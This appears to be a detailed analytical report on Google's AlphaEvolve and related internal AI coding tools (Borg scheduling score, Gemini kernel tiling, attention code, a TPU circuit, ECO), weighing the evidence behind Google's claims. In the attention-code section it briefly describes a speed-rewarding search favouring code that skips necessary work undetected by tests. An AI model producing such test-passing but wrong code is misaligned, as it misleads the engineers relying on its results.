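The team treated scheduling as bin packing with two resources. Machines are the bins, jobs are the items, and each has an amount of processor capacity (CPU) and an amount of memory. Let $c$ be the job's CPU requirement divided by the CPU that the machine has free, and let $m$ be the same fraction for memory. The published rule is

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

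and the machine with the highest score wins, which here means the one closest to zero. The published code calls the two fractions "residuals", which is a little misleading, since they measure what the job would take and not what would be left.

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory. The table shows its score on four machines.

| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score | Left after placing the job |
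|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 CPUs, 144 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB (exact fit) | 1 | 1 | −4 | Nothing |
| 5 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 CPU, 48 GB |

The last machine has the lowest score because the job would use most of its processors and little of its memory, leaving 48 GB that few other jobs could use. This penalty comes from the two ratios in the formula. Their sum, $m/c + c/m$, is 2 when the fractions are equal and grows as they move apart. When they are equal, the job takes the same share of both resources, so the ratio of free CPU to free memory on the machine doesn't change. A job that needs a lot of memory therefore tends to go to a machine with a lot of free memory.

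The other two terms, $c + m$, favor machines with plenty of room. Among perfectly balanced choices, the score rises from −4 for an exact fit toward −2 for a machine with far more free capacity than the job needs. An exact fit therefore ranks lowest among balanced choices, even though it strands nothing. It can also rank below a slightly unbalanced machine, such as one with 8 CPUs and 64 GB free, which would score −3.25 for the same job. But if one fraction is more than about 3.7 times the other, the two ratios alone add up to more than 4, and the machine ranks below any balanced one.

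The rule favors roomy machines, which makes it closer to Borg's original approach of spreading the work than to best fit. It differs from the FunSearch packing functions, which reward a very tight fit. Google DeepMind describes the rule as tailored to its workloads and capacity but doesn't explain this preference. Leaving more room may preserve more options for later jobs.

Borg combines the formula with other objectives when it decides where a job goes. In 2015 these included interrupting as few running jobs as possible, using machines that already had the necessary software, and spreading a job's tasks out so that a single power failure would not stop them all. In production, Borg might therefore choose a machine other than the one with the best score in the table. Google has not published how much weight the new rule carries against the other objectives.

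### Testing and rollout

During the search, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers. The team fed it historical snapshots of the jobs and machine capacity across the fleet. Borg had long had tools for this kind of work. Verma and colleagues describe a simulator that contained a complete copy of the main production code and could load the saved state of a real cell. The white paper doesn't identify the simulator that AlphaEvolve used.

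Because a search that tries many rules on the same snapshots may find one that suits only those snapshots, the team tested the chosen rule on recent workloads and capacity data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule there too, and Google then rolled it out to the whole fleet. According to the white paper, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered on average 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded.

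This was a sensible order of tests, since each step made the next less risky. But Google DeepMind published only a summary of the results. It left out the size of the gain in the simulator and in the test on recent workloads, so nobody outside can check how closely the prediction matched the fleet. It also did not explain how it estimated what the old rule would have done after every machine had switched to the new one. Without some machines still using the old rule, Google would have had to rely on simulation or a comparison with earlier months, when the mix of jobs may have been different.

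The rule's limited role made it fairly safe to deploy. Borg first filters out machines that are unavailable or unable to run the job, and the rule ranks only the rest. A mistake in the formula could make Borg pick a poor machine from that group, but not one with too little memory or too few processors. Google DeepMind calls the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

"Correct" here means only that the chosen machine can run the job. A bad rule could still leave free capacity in pieces too small to use and keep large jobs waiting, as the original Borg rule tended to do. Google could gain confidence that the new rule would avoid this only from the simulator and the later tests.

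### Why Google chose readable code

Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have left the scheduling decisions to a neural network. The white paper reports that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, but gives no figures. It also says engineers would find the code easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. It does not name the rejected system, though the AlphaZero trials on Borg are an obvious candidate.

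As the worked example shows, if Borg puts a job on an odd machine, an engineer can calculate the scores by hand and see which term was responsible. They can also work out in advance how the rule will treat a kind of job that Google has never run. Neither would be easy with a neural network, which is the problem Kohli pointed to. The FunSearch paper had made the same case in 2023, noting that neural networks typically need specialized hardware and that it is notoriously hard to verify that they meet a design specification.

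Speed may also have mattered, though Google does not mention it among its reasons. In 2015, some cells were receiving more than 10,000 tasks a minute, and Borg normally worked through its queue of waiting tasks in less than half a second. The new rule takes only a few additions and divisions per machine, so replacing the old formula would have added almost no work. Keeping the added work that small would have been harder with a neural network.

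### What the 0.7% does not tell us

Google does not disclose the size of the fleet to which the 0.7% applies. In a hypothetical fleet of a million identical machines, the recovered capacity would equal 7,000 machines, though real machines differ widely. It is also unclear how Google combined processors and memory into one percentage, so the rule could have recovered a good deal of one and little of the other.

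We also don't know how much capacity was stranded before the rule. If it was 2% of the fleet, the rule eliminated about a third of the waste, which would be impressive after years of work by specialists. If it was 14%, the rule eliminated only a twentieth. We can't infer the amount from the 3–5% gain of the 2015 hybrid, because Verma and colleagues used a different measure, packing efficiency, and a different baseline, best fit.

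Google published only an average for the AlphaEvolve rule, with no error range, and results may vary widely between cells. It has reported scheduling experiments in more detail before. In 2015, Verma and colleagues compared policies on 15 cells, ran each experiment 11 times per cell with different random seeds, and showed the spread of results. Google Cloud has since repeated the AlphaEvolve average in a post, but this adds no new evidence.

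Outsiders can partly test the rule, since the formula is public and Google has released a month of Borg workload data from May 2011. They could compare the rule with best fit, on jobs more than a decade older than the ones it was designed for, but not with the rule it replaced, because the white paper does not include that rule.

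## Gemini training, attention code and a TPU circuit, up to May 2025

The scheduling rule helps Google fit more jobs of any kind onto its machines. In the other three applications (the training kernel, the attention code and the TPU circuit), AlphaEvolve worked on the computation itself.

### The kernel that trains Gemini

Training a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Google builds Gemini with JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, and its engineers write critical kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX.

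An accelerator chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. A kernel therefore divides a large multiplication into tiles, which are blocks that fit in fast memory near the multiplying circuits, so the chip can reuse each number many times before fetching more. For two $n \times n$ matrices and $t \times t$ tiles, a simple kernel reads about $2n^3/t$ numbers from main memory. With $n = 4{,}096$, that is 137 billion numbers without tiling, about 1.1 billion with tiles of side 128 and under 270 million with tiles of side 512.

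Larger tiles may not fit in the fast memory, and they can waste work at the edges. For example, a matrix with 300 rows needs two tiles of 256 rows, and the second is mostly empty. Three tiles of 100 rows would fit exactly, but a circuit built for blocks of 128 would then be partly idle. According to Google DeepMind, the best choice also depends on how much memory the surrounding operations need, any extra operations merged into the kernel, and details of the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip.

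Engineers had two ways to choose tile sizes. They could run a program that times many sizes and keeps the fastest, but they had to rerun it whenever the input shape changed, which interrupted research. Or an expert could write a heuristic, a function that takes the input shape and returns tile sizes. A good heuristic works immediately for any shape, but writing one takes deep knowledge of both the kernel and the chip. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on Meta's kernel-writing agent, describes a similar difficulty. Experts might see which operations to combine, but they need extensive trial and error to find the right tile sizes for the range of shapes in production.

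Google had AlphaEvolve improve the heuristic. As with scheduling, a small function makes a choice and fixed code does the rest. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, so the search did not depend on the accuracy of a simulator. Google automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve worked on half of them, and the team held back the other half to test the finished heuristic.

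This test served the same purpose as the scheduling rule's test on unseen workloads. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on another kernel-writing agent, cites earlier work by Oliaro and colleagues to report that kernels scored on a few shapes show speedups that shrink in production. Google's test on the second half of its shapes guards against this, unless the two halves were nearly the same. Google DeepMind does not report how many shapes it collected, or whether the published speedup comes from the second half alone.

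The main safeguard was the narrowness of the task. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divided the multiplication, but not the multiplication itself, so Google DeepMind describes the kernel's correctness as maintained "by construction". A poor choice of tiles would make the kernel slow, or stop it from running, but would not make it compute the wrong product. (Different tiles can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding in the last digits, but training normally tolerates that.)

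The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new heuristic than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Google had put the new heuristic into production by the time of the announcement. The white paper includes the code of the scheduling rule but describes the tiling heuristic only in words, so outsiders can't reproduce the speed measurements, even on a TPU rented from Google.

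### What the two percentages imply

Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much of Gemini's training this kernel accounted for. Taken literally, a 23% speedup means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work in the same time. Each run then takes $1/1.23$, or 81.3%, of the old time, which removes 18.7%. Let $f$ be the kernel's share of training time before the change. If everything else took as long as before, then

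$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053$$

so the kernel took about 5% of training time.

However, "23% faster" can also mean a 23% cut in time. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, and InfoQ (2025) reported a 23% reduction in execution time. On that reading, the kernel's share was closer to 4%. The rounding of the 1% leaves more room for error, since the true figure could be from 0.5% to 1.5%.

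| Meaning of "23%" | Kernel time removed | Kernel's share of training, if the saving was exactly 1% | Share, if the saving was 0.5–1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 18.7% | 5.3% | 2.7–8.0% |
| Cut in running time | 23% | 4.3% | 2.2–6.5% |

The kernel accounts for about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would shorten training by only that much. AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that reduction. To cut training time by much more, Google would have to speed up many other parts of the process.

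The calculation assumes that the rest of training stops while this kernel runs. But a chip can multiply matrices while it exchanges data with other chips, and speeding up work that overlaps with something slower saves no time. If there was much overlap, the kernel ran for more than 5% of training time.

Google DeepMind calls the 1% a "corresponding" reduction, which may mean that it calculated the figure from the kernel's share of training time rather than timing whole training runs. It does not name the Gemini model or disclose its training cost. A 1% reduction would save one day on a hypothetical 100-day run. It would also save $1 million for every $100 million that Google spends on computing for training, which is a good return on a few days of automated search.

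The saving in engineers' time may have been worth as much, but Google's two accounts of it differ. In the announcement post, Google DeepMind put the reduction at "from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments". In the white paper, the starting point is "several months of dedicated engineering effort". The first implies a speedup of several times, and the second perhaps ten times or more. One may refer to tuning a single kernel and the other to writing a heuristic for a new chip, but Google does not explain the difference in either document. It is also unclear whether the "days" include the time people spent collecting the shapes and setting up the evaluator.

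Both versions are in line with what others report. *KernelEvolve* reports that Meta's agent cut kernel development from weeks to hours, though that too is a company's account of its own tool. It seems safe to conclude that AlphaEvolve saved Google's kernel engineers weeks of work, but the claim of months rests on one sentence in the white paper and needs more support.

### Attention code for a model on GPUs

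Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. With the lists for all $N$ tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of each query, the output is

$$O = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores every query against every key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

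A straightforward program stores the whole table of $N \times N$ scores, which for 10,000 tokens means 100 million numbers. *AVO* (2026), a paper on evolutionary search with coding agents, explains that on long texts the chip then spends most of its time moving scores in and out of memory. FlashAttention avoids this by working through the keys in tiles. For each query it keeps only the highest score so far, a running sum for the softmax, and a partial output. When a new tile contains a higher score, it multiplies the old sum and output by $e^{m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}}}$, where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the old and new highest scores. The result is the same as with the full table.

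In Google's version, a Pallas kernel performs FlashAttention, and JAX code around it prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. The XLA compiler translates this code into a series of intermediate representations, versions of the program between the engineers' code and the chip's instructions. Each adds more detail about the hardware. AlphaEvolve edited these representations directly.

Google DeepMind says this was hard because the intermediate code is meant for debugging, so developers don't normally edit it, and because the compiler had already optimized it heavily. The team chose a single configuration, which matched "a highly impactful transformer model" that Google runs at scale on GPUs. Google DeepMind doesn't name the model, so we can't tell whether Gemini was again being used to speed up a Gemini model.

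The evaluator measured the total execution time of the kernel and the code around it, and compared each edited program with the original on random inputs. AlphaEvolve needed stricter checks here than for the tiling heuristic because it could change the calculation itself. A search that rewards speed will favor a program that skips necessary work if the tests don't detect the omission. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns AlphaEvolve users in general about this risk, citing fast code that is "subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch".

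Random inputs can easily miss rare cases, such as extreme values that overflow the chip's number format, so Google had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Google DeepMind doesn't describe how the experts did this, and the execution figures don't include the time it took.

The kernel became 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster. In the announcement post, Google DeepMind gave only the first result, as "up to" 32.5%. "Up to" normally indicates the best of several results, but the white paper reports one figure for one configuration. If both figures are increases in speed rather than reductions in running time, the two parts together took between 13% and 24% less time. The exact saving depends on how the time was divided between them, which Google has not published. The saving for the whole model was smaller, since attention is only part of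 its work.

The code around the kernel plausibly had room for improvement. *Ask, Don't Equip* had an agent write attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia GPUs and found that several of the decisive gains lay outside the kernels. One came from a copying step that wasted about 38 microseconds on every call. It also tested the kernels on a deliberately broad range of cases and kept a slow, general kernel for any case the fast code didn't cover. Google's edits applied to one configuration. That is reasonable for a model that handles a lot of traffic in the same configuration, but it doesn't show that the 32% speedup would carry over to others.

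Putting such edits into production is also awkward. A compiler regenerates its output when engineers change the source code, so Google would have to store the edited version and keep it up to date, or modify the compiler to make the same changes. The white paper does not claim that Google did either. Seven months later, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) listed the scheduling, training and chip results under "Proven impact at Google" but left out attention. The omission is consistent with the attention result never having reached production, though a short list in a product announcement is weak evidence.

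### Unneeded bits in a TPU circuit

The third application was chip design. AlphaEvolve received the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimized heavily. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it computes. Skilled engineers usually do this by hand, rewriting the Verilog repeatedly over months.

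AlphaEvolve found what Google DeepMind calls "a simple code rewrite that removed unnecessary bits". The white paper doesn't show the rewrite, but a small example illustrates the idea. An 8-bit number is at most 255, so the sum of two is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits. If the Verilog sets aside 12 bits for the sum, the top three are always zero, and an engineer can delete them along with the logic that handles them.

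A mistake here would have been far more serious than one in the tiling heuristic, because Google can't change a circuit after the chip is made. Any proposal had to pass what Google DeepMind describes as robust verification, and TPU designers confirmed that this one was correct. The acknowledgments credit four people with verifying and validating the change and a fifth with providing the infrastructure to evaluate circuits. Google then added the change to the design of an upcoming TPU but didn't publish how much area or power it saved.

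The saving in the finished chip may have been close to zero. According to the white paper, downstream synthesis tools had "independently caught" the same improvement. These tools turn Verilog into a network of logic gates and routinely remove logic that can't affect the output, so the chip would probably have lost these bits without AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind argues that AlphaEvolve contributed by finding the improvement early, in the source code that engineers read and reuse. This has some value, because cleaner source code is easier to work with and allows a better early estimate of a circuit's size. But the argument is about how AlphaEvolve might help designers, and it is not evidence that the TPU itself was better.

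Google DeepMind's announcement post correctly described the circuit as "key, highly optimized" and reported that the proposal had passed verification and gone into an upcoming TPU, but it omitted the synthesis tools. The launch-day reports by VentureBeat and *Nature* didn't mention them either. The *Nature* report, as reprinted by Scientific American, put the improvement to the next TPU before the 0.7% of computing capacity saved by the scheduling rule, although the evidence for the scheduling rule was much stronger.

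### Is Jeff Dean's "counterintuitive" circuit the same one?

Google later described its chip work with AlphaEvolve in grander terms. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria wrote that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of next-generation TPUs by discovering "more efficient arithmetic circuits", in the plural. Google DeepMind's progress report of May 2026 quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of next-generation TPUs. Two months later, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) called it a "highly efficient, counterintuitive circuit layout", crediting Google DeepMind's account. A layout is normally the physical arrangement of a chip, which is AlphaChip's task, so "layout" is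 probably a loose paraphrase of Dean's "design".

None of these statements shows whether Dean meant the change disclosed in 2025. He didn't name the circuit or the chip, or give a date. There are reasons to think he did mean that change. Both accounts describe a single circuit proposal that went into a coming TPU, and Dean introduced his by saying that AlphaEvolve "began optimizing the lowest levels of hardware", which sounds like a first contribution. The 2025 acknowledgments also list him as a reviewer of the circuit work, so he knew about the earlier change.

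However, "counterintuitive" is an odd word for removing unneeded bits, especially when standard tools had found the same improvement. The progress report also describes AlphaEvolve as by then "a regular tool" for optimizing the design of the next TPUs, so Google's engineers had presumably accepted other changes in the intervening year.

The chip generations don't settle the question. Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t and 8i, on 22 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026). That was two weeks before Dean's statement, so by "next-generation" he could have meant these chips or their successors. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes both chips as designed in partnership with Google DeepMind, which is consistent with Dean's circuit being in them but doesn't prove it. Designing a chip often takes years, so the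 "upcoming" TPU of May 2025 could also have been one of these two.

If the two circuits are the same, Dean's description exaggerates a minor change. If they are different, AlphaEvolve has produced a more impressive circuit than the one in the white paper, but the progress report does not include a measurement of its savings. Until Google identifies the circuit, Dean's statement is not good evidence of a second gain, or that the first was larger than the white paper suggests.

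### Gemini speeding up Gemini

Of the three applications, Google DeepMind presents only the kernel as Gemini improving its own training. In principle, this process can reinforce itself, because the better heuristic that Gemini helps find makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, and a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at finding further improvements.

The developers also suggest a second way to use AlphaEvolve in developing Gemini. AlphaEvolve gets better answers from Gemini than repeated prompting does, and Google could train the next Gemini to give such answers directly, a technique called distillation. This would make the model more capable, whereas the kernel only makes it cheaper to train. In May 2025 the developers called distillation a natural next step but did not report having tried it.

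"AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery" calls the gains "moderate" and says the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. It expects more discoveries as engineers set up good evaluators for more problems. The kernel figures support the word "moderate". Halving Gemini's training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%, and this kernel takes up only about 5% of that time, so speeding it up could supply at most about five.

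## 2024 to 2026: what Google reported about its other Gemini-based internal tools

In October 2024, before Google announced AlphaEvolve, it began telling investors how much of its software AI was writing. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the share at about 25% of new code. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives later figures: "well over 30 percent" in April 2025, "nearly half" from the chief financial officer late that year, and 75% in April 2026. Pichai said the share reached 50% in the fall of 2025.

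### What a share of new code measures

Pichai's full phrase in April 2026 was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to Hindustan Times' *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*. The 75% share therefore describes where the text of the code came from. An autocompleted line that an engineer accepts presumably counts the same as a line in a feature that an agent wrote alone. The phrase doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or something else, or how it treats a suggestion that an engineer accepts and then rewrites.

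A rising share can't tell us whether engineers are producing more. The same three percentages fit two very different histories:

| AI share | If engineers keep writing 100 lines by hand | If the total stays at 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | AI adds 33, total 133 | 75 by hand, 25 by AI |
| 50% | AI adds 100, total 200 | 50 by hand, 50 by AI |
| 75% | AI adds 300, total 400 | 25 by hand, 75 by AI |

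In the first history output triples, and in the second it doesn't change at all.

Nor does the share measure speed, because engineers spend only part of their time writing code and have to check what the AI writes. Suppose writing code takes a fraction $w$ of an engineer's time, AI produces a share $s$ of the code, and prompting for and checking AI code takes a fraction $r$ of the time needed to write it by hand. For the same amount of code, the fraction of working time saved is

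$$w\,s\,(1 - r)$$

If $w$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.5, a 75% share saves about 11% of the engineer's time, but it saves none if checking takes as long as writing.

### A randomized trial of Google's coding tools

Google had directly tested the effect of AI on development speed in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) published the result in *How much does AI impact development speed?* in October, the same month as the 25% figure. They recruited 96 full-time Google engineers and randomly assigned half to work with three AI features and half with the features switched off. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, another adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and the third turned a written request into an edit.

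All the engineers were asked to add the same service, which logs messages from a fictional product. The starting code had 474 lines in ten files, and an engineer was finished when all the tests passed. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and how often people used AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%.

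That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The adjusted result is therefore not statistically significant, although the simple comparison between the groups was ($p = 0.038$). AI probably did help on this task, but the trial doesn't show whether the benefit was small or large. The researchers also acknowledge that they were evaluating their own company's tools and that a task of under three hours can't represent all of an engineer's work. The trial is still much better evidence about speed than the share of code, because it has a control group and a stated margin of error, but it is weak evidence about the tools Google was using by 2026.

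### ECO and the search for slow code

The closest parallel to AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is ECO (Efficient Code Optimizer), which Lin, Maas and colleagues described in *ECO* in March 2025, two months before the AlphaEvolve announcement. Both systems save computing capacity in Google's data centers. AlphaEvolve does this by looking for a new solution to one problem, while ECO searches a code base of billions of lines for places that need fixes Google's engineers have already made elsewhere.

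ECO targets anti-patterns, which are common ways of writing code that work but waste resources. One involves vectors, the standard expandable lists in C++. When a vector runs out of space, the program copies everything in it to a larger block of memory. If the space doubles each time, a program that adds 1,000 items one by one does this ten times and copies more than 1,000 items in total. A programmer who knows roughly how many items are coming can avoid this with one line of code that reserves the space in advance.

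To collect examples, ECO searches Google's history of commits (saved changes to the code) for messages that include benchmark results or mention better performance. It also collects changes praised for efficiency in internal awards and newsletters. The resulting dataset contains about 55,000 commits, with the code before and after each fix.

Most code runs too rarely to be worth fixing, so ECO next looks for functions that use a lot of processor time. Google's profiler regularly samples what programs across the fleet are doing. Much of the processor time shows up in shared functions, such as the one that adds an item to a vector, when the waste is in the code that calls them. ECO therefore attributes the time to the calling function. It generally keeps functions that account for 0.1% to 25% of a program's processor cycles, which leaves more than 10 million candidates.

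A model then converts each candidate into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar pieces of code get similar lists, and ECO retrieves the candidates closest to a known anti-pattern. Searching with the lines that an earlier fix changed worked better than searching with the whole function. When Lin and colleagues placed 63 known cases in a set of 1,803 functions, the accuracy of the top five results was 0.54 with the changed lines and 0.20 with the whole function, where 1 is perfect.

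### How ECO edits, tests and monitors

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Pro 1.0 on Google's private source code and past commits, then used it to write the edits. A small team of engineers chooses which anti-pattern to target and writes the prompt, and ECO applies the prompt at every location it has found.

Gemini was not as good at this as an expert. On three small test programs, an engineer's hand-written fixes made the code 3.59, 1.22 and 1.82 times as fast. With the best style of prompt for each program, Gemini's median edit made it 1.01, 1.06 and 1.22 times as fast. A few edits hurt performance badly, and the worst made a program run about 30 times slower. Lin and colleagues found that the edit that changed the least code usually did at least as well as the median. This helps Google choose an edit, since it can't normally measure the effect until the edit is in production.

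ECO therefore puts each edit through several checks. It builds the program and runs the owning team's tests. If something breaks, automatic tools and Gemini try to repair it, and ECO drops the edit if they can't. Since most tests don't measure speed, Gemini also reviews the edit against a list of common mistakes. An engineer responsible for that code then decides whether to accept the edit. After release, the profiler measures the change in processor use and alerts the team if performance gets worse, so they can reverse the edit.

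The results for three anti-patterns show how much these checks remove:

| | Unnecessary copies | Repeated lookups | Vectors without reserved space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Failed automatic checks | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Accepted and kept | 47% | 15% | 57% |
| Accepted, then reversed | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Normalized cores saved | 331,000 | 125,000 | 618,000 |

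Google's headline success rate of more than 99.5% covers only the edits that reached production. Fewer than half of the edits ECO generated for these three anti-patterns got that far. Human reviewers rejected about a third, after reading roughly 8,000 in total. Lin and colleagues describe the improvements as needing "minimal human effort", which seems a fair description of the work done by the small team that runs ECO, but less so of the work done by the reviewers.

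In all, ECO had contributed more than 6,400 commits, which changed more than 25,000 lines of code and saved over 2 million normalized cores. A normalized core is the computing power of one core on a reference machine, which the paper doesn't identify. The average commit changed about four lines and saved roughly 300 cores, which explains why Google thought it worth asking so many people to review such small edits.

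These savings figures come from measurements of the running fleet, which makes them more credible. But a program's processor use also changes with its traffic, and Lin and colleagues give no error range for the total. Google reports ECO's savings in cores and the scheduling rule's as a percentage of its fleet. It keeps the fleet's size private, so outsiders can't tell which saved more.

### Whether ECO also ran for a year before publication

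ECO was very probably saving capacity by about March 2024. Lin and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it had produced significant savings in every quarter "over the past year". The totals are consistent with this, since saving 2 million cores at about 500,000 per quarter would take four quarters.

ECO may not have started much earlier. Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, and although staff could have had it sooner, or an early ECO could have used another model, a start around the beginning of 2024 fits the evidence. If the paper was the first public account of ECO's work, the disclosure lag was roughly 12 to 15 months, compared with an estimated 12 to 17 months for the scheduling rule. So Google had at least two AI-made improvements running in its data centers by the spring of 2024, and revealed both about a year later.

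ECO is better evidence than the Borg scheduling rule that Google was using a language model throughout that year, because ECO's savings in each new quarter depended largely on Gemini writing new edits. Borg could keep using the scheduling rule without further help from AlphaEvolve.

### Code migration

Large companies regularly have to move code from an old library or data format to a new one, often by making similar changes in thousands of files. In January 2025, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues described Google's use of language models for this work in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* They saw evidence that the models could reduce the time needed "significantly" and make migrations easier to start and finish. They called the article an experience report and said it did not compare their approach with other methods, so it is best read as the judgment of engineers who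 know the work well.

Pichai made a bolder claim in April 2026, when he said that agents and engineers had completed a complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier "with engineers alone". Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called such time comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check". Pichai didn't identify the migration, and a company choosing one example for a conference will choose a good one. He also compared the result with engineers working alone, but AI was already writing over 30% of Google's new code in April 2025, so the speedup over Google's actual practice at the time may have been smaller.

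### Staff-only tools and Gemini 4 Argon

This report has already described the best-documented staff-only tools. ECO's version of Gemini was trained on code that outsiders can't see, and Paradis and colleagues note that external developers couldn't use the features in their trial. Information about more recent tools comes mainly from executives' remarks.

In June 2026, the technology outlet 404 Media reported that many front-line Google engineers questioned how useful the internal coding tools were in practice, even as management promoted them, according to a Chinese summary, 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026). A month later, Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding, according to Stanciuc's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026). Both reports came after the 75% figure but do not contradict it, because a company can generate most of its code with a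 tool that its engineers consider mediocre.

By October 2026 Pichai had abandoned the measure. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influenced every part of the code Google touched. He gave new figures for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest model, which Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* mistakenly describes as an internal coding agent. He said that in the four weeks since Argon's launch, engineers had submitted 30% more changelists (sets of code changes sent for review) and rollbacks (reversals of changes) had fallen by a third.

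These are better measures than a share of code because they describe output and errors, but they are still hard to interpret. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third while changelists rose by 30%, the proportion of changes that engineers reversed fell by almost half. If Pichai meant that the proportion fell by a third, the number fell by only 13%. Changelists also vary in size, so agents could increase the count by splitting work into smaller pieces. Four weeks is a short time to discover bad changes, and Mint points out that the figures don't show how much of the improvement AI caused.

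Google was also using Argon to build Argon's successors. Pichai told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that agents were helping researchers with parts of model development, though Google was still "pretty far" from AI that improves itself without people. This could eventually benefit Google's own work more than anything ECO or AlphaEvolve had produced by 2025. Pichai gave no measurement of the benefit, whereas Google did report a figure for the Gemini training kernel.

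### Prompt headlines and late results

Google's reporting of these tools varied widely in speed and detail:

| What Google reported | When | Delay after the use it describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of new code | October 2024 to April 2026 | Little or none | Executives' statements, with no method |
| Trial of coding tools | October 2024 | About three months after the trial | Randomized trial with a confidence interval |
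| ECO | March 2025 | About a year | Paper with method, rejection rates and fleet measurements |
| Changelists and rollbacks with Argon | October 2026 | About four weeks | Executive's statement, with no control group |

The figures Google released soonest mostly had the least support. The trial is an exception, and it shows that a technical paper doesn't have to take a year. The ECO paper may have needed that long because it reports four quarters of savings. Google could still have announced the tool earlier and published the results later, as it did with AlphaChip.

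Google may also have had different reasons for the two kinds of statement. When it reports the share of its code written by AI, Google tells investors that it is keeping up and customers that its tools work, without revealing anything a competitor could copy. The ECO paper, by contrast, explains how to build the system.

The figures Google published promptly did not make up for the ones it published late. An investor who heard in October 2024 that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code learned nothing about ECO or the scheduling rule, both of which had been in production for months. A more precise percentage would not have helped, because ECO contributed only 25,000 lines in total to a code base of billions and the scheduling rule was seven lines long, too little for either to visibly change the share.

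## After the announcement: later disclosures, public release and independent checks

The Brazilian journalist Bruno Garattoni reported in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos* that only Google could use AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and that the company planned a version for scientists. By late 2025 Terence Tao of UCLA and other mathematicians had used the system in joint work with Google's researchers.

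On 9 December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, which customers could ask to join through their Google representative. Google made it available to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026, according to Beyer (2026) in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

These dates give a second delay, the access lag, which runs from the first production use of an AI-made improvement to the day outsiders could use the system that made it. The table compares it with the disclosure lag for the Borg scheduling rule, using the earliest and latest estimated dates for when the rule went live.

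| Milestone | Date | Months after a mid-May 2024 start | Months after a mid-December 2023 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement (disclosure lag) | 14 May 2025 | 12 | 17 |
| Private preview (access lag, selected customers) | 9 December 2025 | 19 | 24 |
| General availability (access lag, all customers) | 9 July 2026 | 26 | 31 |

Google therefore benefited from AlphaEvolve for at least 19 months before it offered the agent to other companies, and for more than two years before most of them could use it. These delays somewhat overstate Google's lead, because customers got a later and probably much better version than the one that found the scheduling rule.

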